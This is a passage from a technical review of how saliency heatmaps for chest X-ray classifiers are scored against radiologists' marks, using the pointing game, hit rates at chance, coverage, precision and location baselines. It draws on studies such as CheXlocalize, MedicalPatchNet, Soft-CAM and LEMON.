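In the 400-cell example, the shares are 1.00 for region A, 0.22 for B and 0.07 for C. Region A alone scores a hit for any $\tau$. Now suppose, as in the earlier variation, that the four hottest cells were on a metal marker in the corner, and the finding cells they had covered were in region B. The pointing game would record a miss, but the region version with $K = 3$ and $\tau = 0.1$ would still record a hit, because a third of region B would lie on the finding.

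*Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) describes a stricter test, in which multimodal language models name one cell of a grid laid over a CheXlocalize radiograph. The answer counts as a hit only if at least half of the cell lies inside the radiologists' outline. Very small findings would be impossible to hit under this rule, so any overlap counted on the 4.4% of images where no cell met it. This makes the test more lenient for the findings that are hardest to locate.

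Ties can accidentally turn the ordinary pointing game into a region test. Quantus, a software package for scoring explanations, counts a hit if any of the pixels tied for hottest lies in the mask. A pixel-level map usually has one hottest pixel, but in a LIME map the whole top superpixel is tied, often hundreds or thousands of pixels. *Playing the network backward* (2026) examines this rule and reports that, on everyday photographs, drawing one of the tied pixels at random removed most of the advantage that LIME and a similar superpixel method had over the other methods. If region B were the hottest in the 400-cell map, it would score 1 under the Quantus rule and 0.22 on average under a random draw.

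### How often luck scores a hit

A single random point hits with probability equal to the area share. With $K$ independent points, the chance of at least one hit on a finding with area share $g$ is

$$1 - (1 - g)^K$$

If eight points are placed independently and uniformly at random, the probability that at least one lands on a finding covering 10% of the image is $1 - 0.9^8 = 0.57$. The probability is 0.73 for a heart covering 15% of the image and 0.04 for a nodule covering 0.5%.

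A region is more likely than a point to hit the finding by chance, because a region can overlap the finding even when its centre lies outside it. The table below is based on 6 × 6 patches, the same size as region B, placed at random on the 20 × 20 grid with a 4 × 4 finding. Any part of a patch that crosses one edge of the grid reappears at the opposite edge.

| What counts as a hit | One random pick | Eight random picks |
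|---|---|---|
| A single cell inside the finding | 4% | 28% |
| A patch with at least one cell inside | 20% | 84% |
| A patch with τ = 0.1 | 15% | 73% |
| A patch with τ = 0.2 | 9% | 54% |
| A patch with τ = 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

The last row is zero because the finding would fill only 44% of a patch even if it lay entirely inside it. A high $\tau$ therefore rules out hits on findings much smaller than the superpixels, while a low $\tau$ allows many hits by chance.

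Real superpixels don't overlap, so eight of them cover more area than eight random patches. Suppose a radiograph has 50 superpixels and an enlarged heart fills at least a tenth of each of 12 of them. Eight superpixels picked at random would then score a hit 91% of the time, and would score hits in all of 11 such cases about one time in three.

Qin and colleagues scored a hit on all 11 cases of cardiomegaly. Their hit rate over all 24 cases was 95.8% (23 hits), and they treat 95% as a rough reference level. The five cases of atelectasis also had a hit rate of 100%, although their median average precision was only 0.200. With $K = 8$ and $\tau = 0.1$, a hit rate near 100% is weak evidence that the heatmaps located anything. Comparing it with the hit rate of eight superpixels drawn at random from the same images would make it more informative, and would take very little extra work.

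### What a hit leaves out

A hit depends only on where the hottest cell falls. In the 400-cell example, the heat in regions B and C could move to the patient's shoulders. A clinician would then see 96 warm cells in the wrong place, but the map would still score a hit.

It doesn't depend on the other lesions either, so a heatmap that shows only one of two effusions gets full marks.

A strongest point just outside the finding also scores the same as one far from it. If a map has two peaks with saliency values of 1.00 and 0.99 and only the second is on the finding, the map scores zero, but a tiny change in the classifier could turn that into a hit.

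Some versions of the pointing game count heat beyond the strongest point. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) uses an extended game because earlier researchers had found the original too forgiving. This version keeps enough of the hottest pixels to account for a chosen share of the total heat, then checks whether those pixels lie inside the box. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes an energy-based game, whose score is the share of all the heat that lies inside the box. For the 400-cell map, that is 32 units out of 144, or 0.22. Although the method is called a game, this score is a kind of precision rather than a hit rate.

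*Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) points out that misses may be the most informative cases, because they can show that the classifier is using an unexpected part of the image. A hit rate only counts these misses against the saliency method, so anyone looking for shortcuts would want to inspect their heatmaps individually.

### Findings that stay in one place

The heart's position varies little on frontal films, so a dot always placed at its usual centre would land inside almost every enlarged heart and score a hit in the pointing game, without using the image or the classifier. Similarly, a fixed box passed Qiu's lenient overlap test on every cardiomegaly case.

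The large effusions that collect at the bottom of the lungs are partly predictable in the same way. Nodules and masses can appear almost anywhere in the lungs, so a fixed dot would rarely hit them. The CheXlocalize paper lists this difference among its limitations and suggests that future work examine it. An obvious control would be to take, for each finding, the single point that lies inside the most training masks and report its hit rate on the test images. None of the chest X-ray hit rates below comes with such a control.

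A heatmap that reflects real evidence may even do worse than the dot. *MedicalPatchNet* notes that radiologists mark the whole heart, whereas saliency methods tend to highlight the edges that best distinguish an enlarged heart from a normal one. The peak of such a map can easily fall just outside the radiologists' outline. In that paper's tests on CheXlocalize, Grad-CAM hit only 37.6% of enlarged hearts, and a fixed dot would almost certainly have hit more.

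### Grad-CAM against radiologists on CheXlocalize

The CheXlocalize team reported both hit rates and IoU for the same heatmaps. Grad-CAM's average hit rate was 29.4% lower (95% confidence interval 23.1% to 35.5%) than that of the points marked by the three benchmark radiologists.

| | IoU | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between Grad-CAM and radiologists | 24.0% | 29.4% |
| Findings on which Grad-CAM was significantly worse | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
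| Findings on which Grad-CAM was significantly better | 2 of 10 | None |
| Largest gap, for lung lesions | 76.2% | 65.9% |

Grad-CAM beat the radiologists on IoU for two findings, atelectasis and consolidation, but not on hit rate, where the radiologists only have to mark a point. This supports the earlier suspicion that it won on IoU because the outlines were loose, since loose outlines don't give a broad heatmap an advantage over a radiologist when only a point is scored.

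The two columns may not cover quite the same cases. The main IoU results left out findings that the classifier missed, but the hit rates appear to include them, because every heatmap has a hottest pixel, however low the predicted probability. Some of the larger gap could therefore come from the classifier's misses.

For support devices, Grad-CAM's hit rate was only 35.5%, compared with 93.3% for the radiologists, even though the network's AUROC was 0.969. As with IoU, the heatmap's coarse grid could explain much of this shortfall. A vertical catheter one hundredth as wide as the film covers the centre of one of the heatmap's 14 columns in only about one in seven positions. The network could therefore recognise a catheter from the catheter's own pixels and still produce a heatmap that peaks just beside it.

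The radiologists' hit rate was above 0.9 for four findings: pneumothorax (1.000), cardiomegaly (0.972), support devices (0.933), and enlarged cardiomediastinum (0.957), a widened outline of the heart and the structures around it. Problems with the reference marks are unlikely to explain a heatmap's misses on these findings. The rate was much lower for consolidation (0.510) and general lung opacity (0.559), so one radiologist's chosen point often fell outside the area other radiologists had outlined. A heatmap that hits half the time on those two findings does about as well as a radiologist.

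The team argue for reporting both metrics because even experts' outlines often overlap poorly, partly because training differs between countries and institutions. A point shows whether two readers mean the same abnormality even when they would draw its edge differently. The team therefore recommend hit rate for measuring what they call diagnostic attention and IoU for measuring extent. That seems right, but a high hit rate on a finding that is large or fixed in location needs to be compared with a location baseline before it can count as evidence of attention.

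### Hit rates at three hospitals

Chapagai and colleagues scored Grad-CAM maps from their DenseNet and from a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and uses attention layers to combine information across them. Both models were trained on the same NIH radiographs and classified them almost equally well, with average AUROCs of 0.847 and 0.837, but their heatmaps differed in how often the strongest point fell on the finding.

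| Reference marks | Findings scored | DenseNet | Vision transformer | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXlocalize, where radiologists also marked a point | 520 | 0.575 | 0.381 | 0.888 |
| CheXlocalize, all outlined findings | 827 | 0.541 | 0.368 | |
| NIH boxes | 191 | 0.487 | 0.188 | |
| VinDr-CXR boxes | 1,243 | 0.327 | 0.224 | |

In the second and third rows, both networks have higher hit rates at Stanford than at the hospital whose images they were trained on, more likely because the Stanford targets are bigger than because the networks locate findings better there. Qiu measured the median CheXlocalize mask at 19.4% of the image and the typical ChestX-ray14 box at 8.2%. If the chest fills about half the film, a random point inside the chest would hit targets of those sizes about 39% and 16% of the time.

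The vision transformer scored 0.368 and 0.188, close to both figures. The comparison is rough because Qiu's CheXlocalize figure covers a somewhat different mix of findings, and because the average area would be a better guide than the median. Even so, these two scores give little evidence that the transformer's heatmaps did more than favour the chest. The DenseNet scored clearly above both figures.

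The transformer probably scored poorly because Grad-CAM doesn't suit that kind of network. Its Grad-CAM scores for concentration on the chest correlated only weakly with those from LIME and SHAP, another attribution method (0.079 to 0.222), while the LIME and SHAP scores agreed fairly well with each other (0.508 to 0.615). Chapagai and colleagues therefore call Grad-CAM a weak explainer for the transformer.

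Results for flagged findings support the same conclusion. On CheXlocalize, the DenseNet's hit rate rose from 0.541 over all outlined findings to 0.687 over those it flagged, as expected if it flagged findings based on the regions where they appear. The transformer's hit rate fell from 0.368 to 0.151. A classifier that detects findings reasonably well is unlikely to rely on the wrong region mainly when it is right, so the heatmaps are more likely to be wrong.

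Hit rates varied more between findings than between hospitals. The DenseNet's peak fell inside the box for 96.4% of enlarged hearts at NIH, but for only 5.3% of cases of pleural thickening at VinDr-CXR. Pleural thickening is often a narrow strip along the edge of the lung, so it has a small area share and the 10 × 10 grid can easily miss it. The transformer's peak never fell inside an NIH box for infiltration or pneumothorax.

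A hospital's overall hit rate depends heavily on its mix of findings. VinDr-CXR has the lowest DenseNet score, and its annotated findings include pleural thickening and fibrosis, neither of which has boxes in the NIH data. So the fall from 0.487 to 0.327 doesn't measure how much the heatmaps deteriorated when the network was tested on images from Hanoi.

### The best pointer can be the worst outliner

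MedicalPatchNet is a classifier built so that its heatmap needs no separate saliency method. It cuts a 512-pixel radiograph into 64 patches, each 64 pixels square, and runs the same network, an EfficientNetV2-S, on every patch independently. If $z_i$ is the raw score that patch $i$ gives a finding, the score for the whole image is the plain average

$$Z = \frac{1}{64}\sum_{i=1}^{64} z_i$$

and a sigmoid turns $Z$ into a probability. The patches exchange no information before the averaging, so the map of the $z_i$ is an exact account of how much each patch contributed. To get smoother maps, its developers can shift the image slightly, run the classifier again and average the results. The design cost almost nothing in classification on the ten CheXlocalize findings, where the mean AUROC was 0.907, against 0.908 for an ordinary EfficientNetV2-S that sees the whole image.

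The developers compared two versions of the patch map with three saliency methods applied to the ordinary network. The "raw" map shows the patch scores, and the "scaled" map multiplies them by the predicted probability. The last column of the table includes false alarms and missed findings, both of which have an IoU of zero.

| Heatmap | Mean hit rate | Mean IoU, correctly flagged findings | Mean IoU, with false alarms and misses |
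|---|---|---|---|
| Patch map, raw | 0.485 | 0.164 | 0.056 |
| Patch map, scaled | 0.471 | 0.168 | 0.069 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.376 | 0.227 | 0.052 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.325 | 0.238 | 0.054 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.303 | 0.215 | 0.049 |
| Radiologists | 0.814 | | |

The raw patch map has the highest hit rate of the five but the lowest IoU on correctly flagged findings. Grad-CAM++ has the highest IoU on those findings but the fourth-highest hit rate. This may be because a patch map peaks where the local evidence is most distinctive, which is often a small part of the finding, while Grad-CAM methods produce broad blobs that cover more of it.

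Zhang and colleagues saw the same reversal on photographs. They tested two versions of their method, a plain one and one that subtracted the evidence against an object from the evidence for it. On one network, the subtracted version scored 85.1% in the pointing game on PASCAL VOC, against 79.3% for the plain version. But when they drew boxes around the main object in a different image collection, the subtracted version had an error rate of 57.0%, against 38.7% for the plain one. They explained that the subtracted maps usually highlight only the most distinctive part of an object. The subtracted version would therefore suit directing a reader's eye to an abnormality, while the plain version would be better for measuring it.

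The order changes again in the final column, where the patch maps lead. The developers consider this the most clinically relevant IoU because it penalises heat shown for findings that aren't there. Part of the scaled map's lead probably comes from the scaling itself. It dims the whole map when the predicted probability is low, which keeps more false alarms below the threshold. This gain is useful in practice, but it reflects the classifier's confidence rather than the position of the heat.

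The two patch maps have different hit rates, even though multiplying a map by one positive number can't move its hottest point. For support devices, the raw map scored 0.668 and the scaled map 0.409, a larger difference than most changes of saliency method made. The difference must come from a later step, most likely the averaging over shifted copies, each of which has its own predicted probability.

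Rare findings also strongly affect the averages. For pneumothorax, which had only about ten cases, the raw map scored 0.794 (confidence interval 0.500 to 1.000) and Grad-CAM scored 0.195 (0 to 0.500). Excluding pneumothorax and lung lesions shrinks the raw map's average lead over Grad-CAM from 0.11 to 0.02. Excluding support devices as well puts Grad-CAM ahead, 0.44 to 0.40. The scaled map's lead is steadier, at 0.07 across the eight more common findings.

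Some of the pneumothorax hits may come from heatmaps that peak on a chest tube, which doctors insert to drain trapped air, rather than on the pneumothorax itself. In one radiograph that the classifiers wrongly labelled as pneumothorax, all four heatmaps highlighted a chest tube. In a patient who does have a pneumothorax, the tube may run through the area the radiologist outlined, and a peak on the tube would then count as a hit.

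The choice of network may matter more than anything in the table. The radiologists' mean hit rate on CheXlocalize was 0.814, and the CheXlocalize team's Grad-CAM maps were 29.4% below it, which implies a mean of about 0.57. Grad-CAM on the ordinary EfficientNetV2-S scored 0.376 on the same outlines, but the CheXlocalize team had used a different network and averaged the heatmaps of several trained copies. MedicalPatchNet's 0.485 beats Grad-CAM on its own kind of network but is still below the CheXlocalize team's 0.57.

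## Coverage and precision of the top-K regions

A region-based hit requires only one of the K strongest regions to touch the finding. Coverage and precision measure how much these regions overlap the finding. Coverage is the share of the reference mask that the regions contain, and precision is the share of the regions that lies inside the mask.

Qin and colleagues compute both from the K superpixels with the largest positive weights. Write $S_j$ for a kept superpixel, $w_j$ for its weight, $G$ for the reference mask and $r_j = |S_j \cap G|/|S_j|$ for the share of the superpixel inside the mask. Then

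$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_j |S_j \cap G|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{weighted precision} = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,r_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

A plainer alternative, area precision, counts every selected pixel equally:

$$\text{area precision} = \frac{\sum_j |S_j \cap G|}{\sum_j |S_j|}$$

A fourth quantity, the heat share, is the fraction of the regions' total heat that lies inside the mask. In the 400-cell example, regions A, B and C have weights of 3, 2 and 1.

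| K | Regions | Coverage | Weighted precision | Area precision | Heat share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 25% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | A, B | 75% | 69% | 30% | 33% |
| 3 | A, B, C | 100% | 59% | 16% | 22% |

For example, the weighted precision at K = 2 is $(3 \times 1 + 2 \times 8/36)/5 = 0.69$. The background has no heat, so the heat share in the last row is also the share for the whole map.

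Coverage $C$ and area precision $P$ together fix the IoU of the selected area:

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{IoU}} = \frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{P} - 1$$

An IoU of 0.25 can come from a region that contains the whole finding and is four times its size ($C = 1$, $P = 0.25$), or from one that lies entirely inside the finding and covers a quarter of it ($C = 0.25$, $P = 1$). The first map would show a radiologist the whole abnormality along with a lot of healthy lung, and the second would show only part of the abnormality. Both maps get the same IoU, which is the best reason to report coverage and precision separately. The formula doesn't work with weighted precision.

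### What a region's weight counts

At K = 3, region A makes up 4 of the 100 selected cells but has half of the total weight. Because A lies entirely inside the finding, it raises the weighted precision to 59%, although only 16% of the selected area is inside. If A's weight were 30 instead of 3, the weighted precision would be 92% for the same selected area. A reader who sees "precision 59%" could therefore wrongly conclude that most of the highlighted area is diseased.

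Whether the weighted figure is therefore inflated depends on what a weight means. In *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) worked out the weights LIME approaches when it uses many altered copies of an image. For models that respond smoothly to their inputs, a superpixel's weight is close to the sum of the Integrated Gradients values of its pixels. The weight is then a total for the whole superpixel, so region B's weight of 2 would be spread over 36 cells and region A's weight of 3 over only four.

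On that reading, weighted precision is a fair estimate of the share of evidence inside the finding if the evidence is spread evenly within each patch. The heatmap exaggerates region B's contribution because it gives all 36 of the region's cells the full value of 2. A paper that reports only one of the two metrics should say which, because heat share describes what a viewer sees on the screen, while weighted precision describes how the fitted model divides up the evidence.

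This matters because the way the image is divided can change the weighted precision. Suppose region B is split into two halves of 18 cells, with all eight of its finding cells in one half. If each half kept B's weight of 2, the heatmap would look the same, but the weighted precision of A and the two halves would fall from 69% to 56%. If the halves shared B's weight, with 1 each, the precision would stay at 69%.

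Real weights don't always divide so neatly. Garreau and Mardaoui also analysed a simple detector that responds only when every pixel of a shape is bright. When superpixel boundaries cut the shape into $p$ pieces, each piece gets a weight of about $1/2^{p-1}$. A shape inside one superpixel gets a weight of about 1, but if it is cut into four, each piece gets about 1/8, for a total of about 1/2. A chest X-ray classifier is far more complicated, but if an enlarged heart's outline crosses many superpixels, the pieces could similarly get small weights and drop out of the top K even though the classifier depends on all of them.

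An important patch can also get almost no weight because LIME has barely changed it. By default, LIME switches a superpixel off by filling it with its own average colour, and Garreau and Mardaoui point out that the weight can be near zero if the filled version looks much like the original. Superpixel algorithms group pixels of similar brightness, and a large pleural effusion is often an even white area. Patches inside it may therefore get little weight and rank below those along its upper edge, where white meets dark lung.

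### How K and region size determine coverage

Coverage never falls as K increases, so researchers can raise it by choosing a larger K. K has no standard value. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) notes that LIME leaves the number of superpixels to the user, with no rule for choosing it. Garreau and Mardaoui describe five as usual, and Qin and colleagues use eight.

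Coverage depends on the size of the superpixels as much as on how many are selected. If a heart covers 15% of the film and the software cuts the image into 100 equal superpixels, the best eight can cover at most 8/15 of the heart, or 53%. If the software cuts the image into 25, eight superpixels cover 32% of the film and can contain the whole heart. Eight picked at random would cover 8% of the heart on average in the first case and 32% in the second, because the expected coverage of a random selection equals the share of the image selected.

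For a nodule covering 0.5% of the film, large superpixels make high coverage easy and high precision nearly impossible. A superpixel that covers 4% of the film and contains the entire nodule has an $r_j$ of only 0.125. The other seven superpixels would usually contain none of the nodule, so even a map that ranked the right superpixel first would have a precision well below 12.5%, unless that superpixel had nearly all the weight.

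Superpixels also vary in size within an image. *LIMEcraft* (2021), which presents a version of LIME with hand-drawn regions, reports that noise in medical images can produce superpixels of very different sizes, which changes the area that LIME marks as relevant. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) compared segmentation algorithms on images of malaria. Compact watershed, which produced small, even patches, did best, and every alternative to LIME's default algorithm, quickshift, included less irrelevant area than quickshift did. The paper notes that such patches might do worse where the target is large and uneven, as many findings on chest X-rays are.

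A report of coverage should also give the share of the film that the K regions take up and the coverage that K randomly chosen superpixels achieve on the same images.

### Fixed patches in Soft-CAM

Equal-sized patches remove the dependence on a segmentation algorithm. In *Soft-CAM*, Djoumessi and Berens (2025) enlarge each heatmap to the size of the image, cut it into patches of 33 × 33 pixels and rank the patches by average heat. Top-k patch precision is the share of the $k$ hottest patches that overlap the radiologists' boxes. With $k = 1$, this is close to the pointing game.

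A patch counts as correct if it overlaps the box by even one pixel, which in effect enlarges every box. A square box covering 5% of a 512-pixel image touches about 20 of the 240 or so patches, so a patch chosen at random counts as correct about 8% of the time. Box size also limits precision at large $k$. With this box, even a perfect map can have only about 20 correct patches in its top 30, a precision of 67%. A nodule 16 pixels wide touches at most four patches, so precision at $k = 15$ can't exceed 27%.

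Soft-CAM changes the classifier to apply the final linear layer to every cell before averaging instead of after, which gives an evidence map for each class. Djoumessi and Berens also train versions with a penalty on the evidence map. A lasso penalty pushes weak cells to zero and gives a "sparse" map, and a ridge penalty shrinks large values and gives a denser one.

Djoumessi and Berens compared these maps with standard saliency methods on RSNA pneumonia images, and also computed two scores from the whole map. Activation precision is the heat share, counting only positive heat. Activation sensitivity divides the positive heat inside the boxes by the boxes' area. These are the results for a ResNet-50:

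| Map | Top-15 patch precision | Activation precision | Activation sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.286 | 0.040 |
| Score-CAM | 0.72 | 0.470 | 0.318 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.525 | 0.252 |
| Soft-CAM, no penalty | 0.74 | 0.526 | 0.251 |
| Soft-CAM, sparse | 0.78 | 0.654 | 0.182 |

Every method scores higher on patch precision than on heat share, and the scores differ less between methods. Integrated Gradients has 56% of its top patches on the boxes but only 29% of its heat. The top 15 patches cover about 6% of the image, so patch precision leaves out any heat in the rest of it.

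Grad-CAM and the unpenalised Soft-CAM score almost identically, as expected. When a network ends in a single linear layer, as a ResNet does, averaging before or after that layer gives the same result, so the unpenalised evidence map is essentially an ordinary class activation map. The gain in precision comes from the lasso penalty, which also lowers sensitivity somewhat. The ridge penalty instead lowers precision, to 0.440, and raises sensitivity, to 0.316.

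Djoumessi and Berens describe activation sensitivity as the fraction of the annotated region that the explanation covers, but the formula gives the average heat inside the boxes, which depends on how the map is scaled. In the 400-cell example, with the hottest cell scaled to 1, activation sensitivity is 0.67. If one of the four hottest cells had a heat of 9 instead of 3, activation sensitivity would fall to 0.26, even though every cell of the finding would still have some heat. This probably explains much of the low score of 0.040 for Integrated Gradients, whose maps have a few very hot pixels and many faint ones. A low activation sensitivity may mean that the map missed the finding, or only that it was faint there.

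### Heat share and annotation coverage

Heat share is the simplest of these scores to reproduce because it requires no K or threshold. Its chance level is the area share, because evenly spread heat would put exactly that fraction inside the mask. In the 400-cell example, the heat share of 22% is 5.5 times the 4% expected by chance.

The same sum works with any region, including one that no radiologist drew. *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays* (2025) had no location marks, so it reports a "lung attention ratio", the share of Grad-CAM heat inside a fixed, rough outline of the lungs, counting only the top 20% of heat values. A high ratio shows that the heat is on the chest rather than the corners of the film, but not whether it is on the pneumonia or even in the correct lung.

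In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) call heat share "all-saliency precision" and pair it with two other scores. Top-saliency precision is the share of the hottest pixels that lie inside the boxes. Annotation coverage is the share of boxes with at least 1% of their pixels among the hottest. Faruqui and Dubey set the threshold this low because a rough box may contain mostly normal tissue, and a map that highlights only the diseased part shouldn't be penalised.

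Their definition counts pixels at or above the map's median as the hottest, which is normally half the image. With half the image selected, top-saliency precision can't exceed 30% for a heart that fills 15% of the image, or 8% for a finding that covers 4%. In the 400-cell map, three quarters of the cells are zero, so the median is also zero and the rule keeps the entire image. Top-saliency precision is then 4%, and every box counts as reached.

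Faruqui and Dubey used these scores to study the effect of penalising Grad-CAM heat outside the radiologists' boxes during training. They trained DenseNet-121 classifiers on VinDr-CXR for seven findings, one finding at a time. As they strengthened the penalty, all-saliency precision rose and annotation coverage fell. Classifiers trained without the penalty had fairly high coverage because their diffuse heat reached most boxes. A map that highlights nearly everything therefore scores well when coverage is the only measure.

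*Learning from the Right Regions* (Faruqui and Dubey, 2026), a follow-up on 14 findings, shows how far the two scores can diverge. Faruqui and Dubey trained four kinds of network to predict all the findings at once, and penalised the heat for each finding using only that finding's boxes. This time they counted pixels as hot if they reached half the map's maximum, which avoids the problem with zeros. One of the networks was a vision transformer that reads the image in patches of 16 pixels.

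| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | No penalty | Full penalty |
|---|---|---|
| All-saliency precision (heat share) | 0.052 | 0.551 |
| Top-saliency precision | 0.057 | 0.594 |
| Annotation coverage | 0.539 | 0.548 |

After training, ten times as much of the heat fell inside the boxes (precision), but the share of the boxes that the heat reached (coverage) barely changed. Judged by coverage alone, the training would seem to have had no effect. The large rise in precision is less surprising than it looks, because the network was penalised during training for the share of strong heat outside the boxes, which is close to what precision measures.

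The team also handled multiple readers differently for the two scores. They pooled the boxes of all the VinDr-CXR readers, which gave 3,647 boxes for 1,561 image-finding pairs. They merged the boxes into one mask per finding to calculate precision, but counted each box separately to calculate coverage, so an abnormality that three readers boxed counts three times. More readers probably box conspicuous abnormalities, which would raise the coverage.

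Box size limits precision here too. Faruqui and Dubey found that all-saliency precision could be close to zero for findings with very small boxes, such as pleural thickening, even when the heat was visibly near the right structure. These boxes were smaller than one Grad-CAM cell. They advise against comparing the score between findings with boxes of very different sizes.

### LEMON: every family of score on the same cases

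Qin and colleagues tested LEMON, their extension of LIME, on REFLACX. Unusually, they measured pixel ranking, thresholded overlap, hits, coverage and precision on the same heatmaps.

They explain CaMCheX, a classifier that Sloan, Simpson and Mirmehdi (2025) describe in *Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification*. It combines radiographs with vital signs, such as temperature and heart rate, and with the clinical indication, a short text giving the reason for the examination. For the LEMON test, it received each patient's clinical indication, vital signs and one frontal radiograph.

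LEMON cuts the radiograph into superpixels, the text into words or parts of words and the vital signs into separate fields. As in LIME, it switches off random subsets of these units and records the classifier's raw score $f(z)$ for each altered copy $z$. It then fits a single linear model to all the units at once. In the notation of the earlier LIME formula, the fit minimises

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - w_0 - w\cdot z'\big)^2 + a\sum_m \tau_m\lVert w_m\rVert + b\sum_j |w_j|$$

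The first term is LIME's weighted fit with a constant $w_0$ added. The second term can remove a whole kind of input, such as all the vital signs, while the third can remove single units. In the second term, $w_m$ holds the weights of one kind of input and $\tau_m$ adjusts for its size. The constants $a$ and $b$ set the strength of these two penalties.

Qin and colleagues scored only findings with a predicted probability of at least 0.7 and a high-certainty ellipse. They give the certainty cut-off as "above 4" in one place and "at least 4" in another. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues set level 5 of the REFLACX certainty scale at over 90% and level 4 at 75%, so the second cut-off would admit less certain marks.

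Twenty-four study-finding pairs passed: 11 for cardiomegaly, five for atelectasis, five for pleural effusion and three for oedema. The table gives medians for every metric except the hit rate. As before, K is 8 and τ is 0.1.

| Score | Reference level | All 24 | Cardiomegaly (11) | Pleural effusion (5) | Atelectasis (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast z-score | 2.0 | 2.289 | 2.476 | 2.322 | 1.212 |
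| Pixel average precision | 0.45 | 0.497 | 0.504 | 0.713 | 0.200 |
| IoU-AUC | 0.20 | 0.241 | 0.270 | 0.214 | 0.128 |
| Coverage | 95% | 97.2% | 90.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Weighted precision | 40% | 41.2% | 43.4% | 62.6% | 23.9% |
| Hit rate | 95% | 95.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The overall column meets all six reference levels set by Qin and colleagues, who conclude that the positive evidence aligns consistently with the radiologists' ellipses. The columns for single findings are less uniform.

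### The atelectasis cases

Atelectasis meets the reference level for coverage and hits but falls below it on the other four scores. Coverage and hits are the two scores that rise when the selected regions get larger.

A coverage of 100% with a precision of 23.9% suggests that the eight superpixels together covered about four times the area of the ellipse. This estimate is rough, because the precision is weighted and the two medians may come from different patients. The average precision of 0.200 is consistent with it. A region of uniform heat that contained the whole finding and was four times its size would score 0.25, so the ranking of heat within the selected area seems not to have improved localisation.

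Qin and colleagues report an interquartile range of 1.063 to 1.481 for the five z-scores. The usual way of computing quartiles makes these the second-lowest and second-highest values, so at least four of the five maps scored well below 2.0.

A map that highlights the whole chest evenly makes a useful comparison. Suppose the chest fills 14 × 14 cells of the 20 × 20 grid and the finding fills 7 × 7, about an eighth of the film. The uniform map would have a coverage of 100%, a precision of 25%, an average precision of 0.25 and a z-score of 1.6, and it would score a hit. LEMON's median for atelectasis is no better on any of these measures. If the real ellipses were much smaller than an eighth of the film, LEMON's precision would compare more favourably, since the uniform map's precision is only 8% for a finding of 4 × 4 cells. LEMON's z-score would still be no better than the uniform map's, which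 would be 1.3.

Some of the shortfall comes from disagreement between radiologists about where to draw the reference marks. In REFLACX, the radiologists' average IoUs with each other for atelectasis were 0.29 and 0.37. Two equal-sized marks with those IoUs share 45% and 54% of their area, so a second radiologist's ellipse might have a precision of about 50%, roughly twice LEMON's 23.9%.

Pleural effusion looks better. Its precision of 62.6% is higher than expected from the overlap between radiologists, and its average precision of 0.713 is the best in the table. But there were only five cases, and a location baseline could also do well on them.

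### Reference levels that a fixed patch can meet

Qin and colleagues describe their six reference levels as heuristic. They apply the same levels to every finding, although the score a map can get by chance, or by highlighting the same area in every image, depends heavily on the finding's size and position.

A uniform patch of 11 × 11 cells might sit in the heart's usual place on the 20 × 20 grid, whatever the radiograph or classifier. An enlarged heart of 8 × 8 cells could lie anywhere inside that patch.

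| Score | Reference level | Fixed patch | LEMON, cardiomegaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast z-score | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.476 |
| Pixel average precision | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.504 |
| IoU-AUC | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.270 |
| Coverage | 95% | 100% | 90.4% |
| Weighted precision | 40% | 53% | 43.4% |
| Hit rate | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The fixed patch passes every test, and LEMON beats it only on the z-score, and narrowly. Ties raise the patch's IoU-AUC, because every percentile cut keeps the whole patch, but its other scores don't depend on them. Real hearts vary more in size and position than this grid allows, so a fixed patch would do somewhat worse on real X-rays. Even so, nearly half of the 24 cases were cardiomegaly, and for those cases the reference levels can't distinguish a map that found the heart from one that would highlight the same area in any image.

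The problem affects pneumonia as well as the heart. Arun and colleagues' average training mask for pneumonia had an average precision of 0.465, also above the 0.45 level.

### Twenty-four cases

Five hits in five cases is a hit rate of 100%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 100%. For the 11 hearts, the lower limit is 72%. For all 24 cases, with 23 hits, the interval runs from 79% to 99.9%. Even with no misses, it would take 72 cases to put the lower limit above the 95% reference level.

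The perfect rows could also be due to chance. In the earlier example with a small finding, eight random patches scored a hit 73% of the time. At that rate, they would hit five out of five about 20% of the time.

One more miss would have lowered the hit rate to 22 of 24 (91.7%) and changed the overall verdict. The overall precision of 41.2% was also barely above its reference level, and the middle half of the cases ranged from 23.3% to 55.4%. The intervals may also be too narrow, because a patient with both an effusion and an enlarged heart can supply two of the 24 cases, and those two aren't independent.

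Choosing the top eight superpixels also adds some noise. Qin and colleagues compared LEMON's feature rankings across repeated runs on questions about everyday photographs. The rank correlation was 0.679 for one model and 0.602 for another. If the rankings are no steadier on radiographs, a superpixel near the cut-off could be in the top eight on one run but not the next, which would change the coverage.

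The scores also cover only findings that the classifier was confident about and that a radiologist considered nearly certain. The test excludes cases where the probability was 0.5 or the shadow was ambiguous, which is when a clinician would probably look at a heatmap most carefully. It also excludes false alarms, because a finding that isn't there has no ellipse to compare with the heatmap.

### Evidence outside the image

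When a classifier also takes text as input, overlap on the image tests only part of the explanation. Qin and colleagues estimate how much each kind of input contributes by adding up the absolute weights in the fitted model. On average, the image had 68% of the weight, the text 26% and the vital signs 6%. The image's share was 83% for pleural effusion, 75% for cardiomegaly and 63% for atelectasis.

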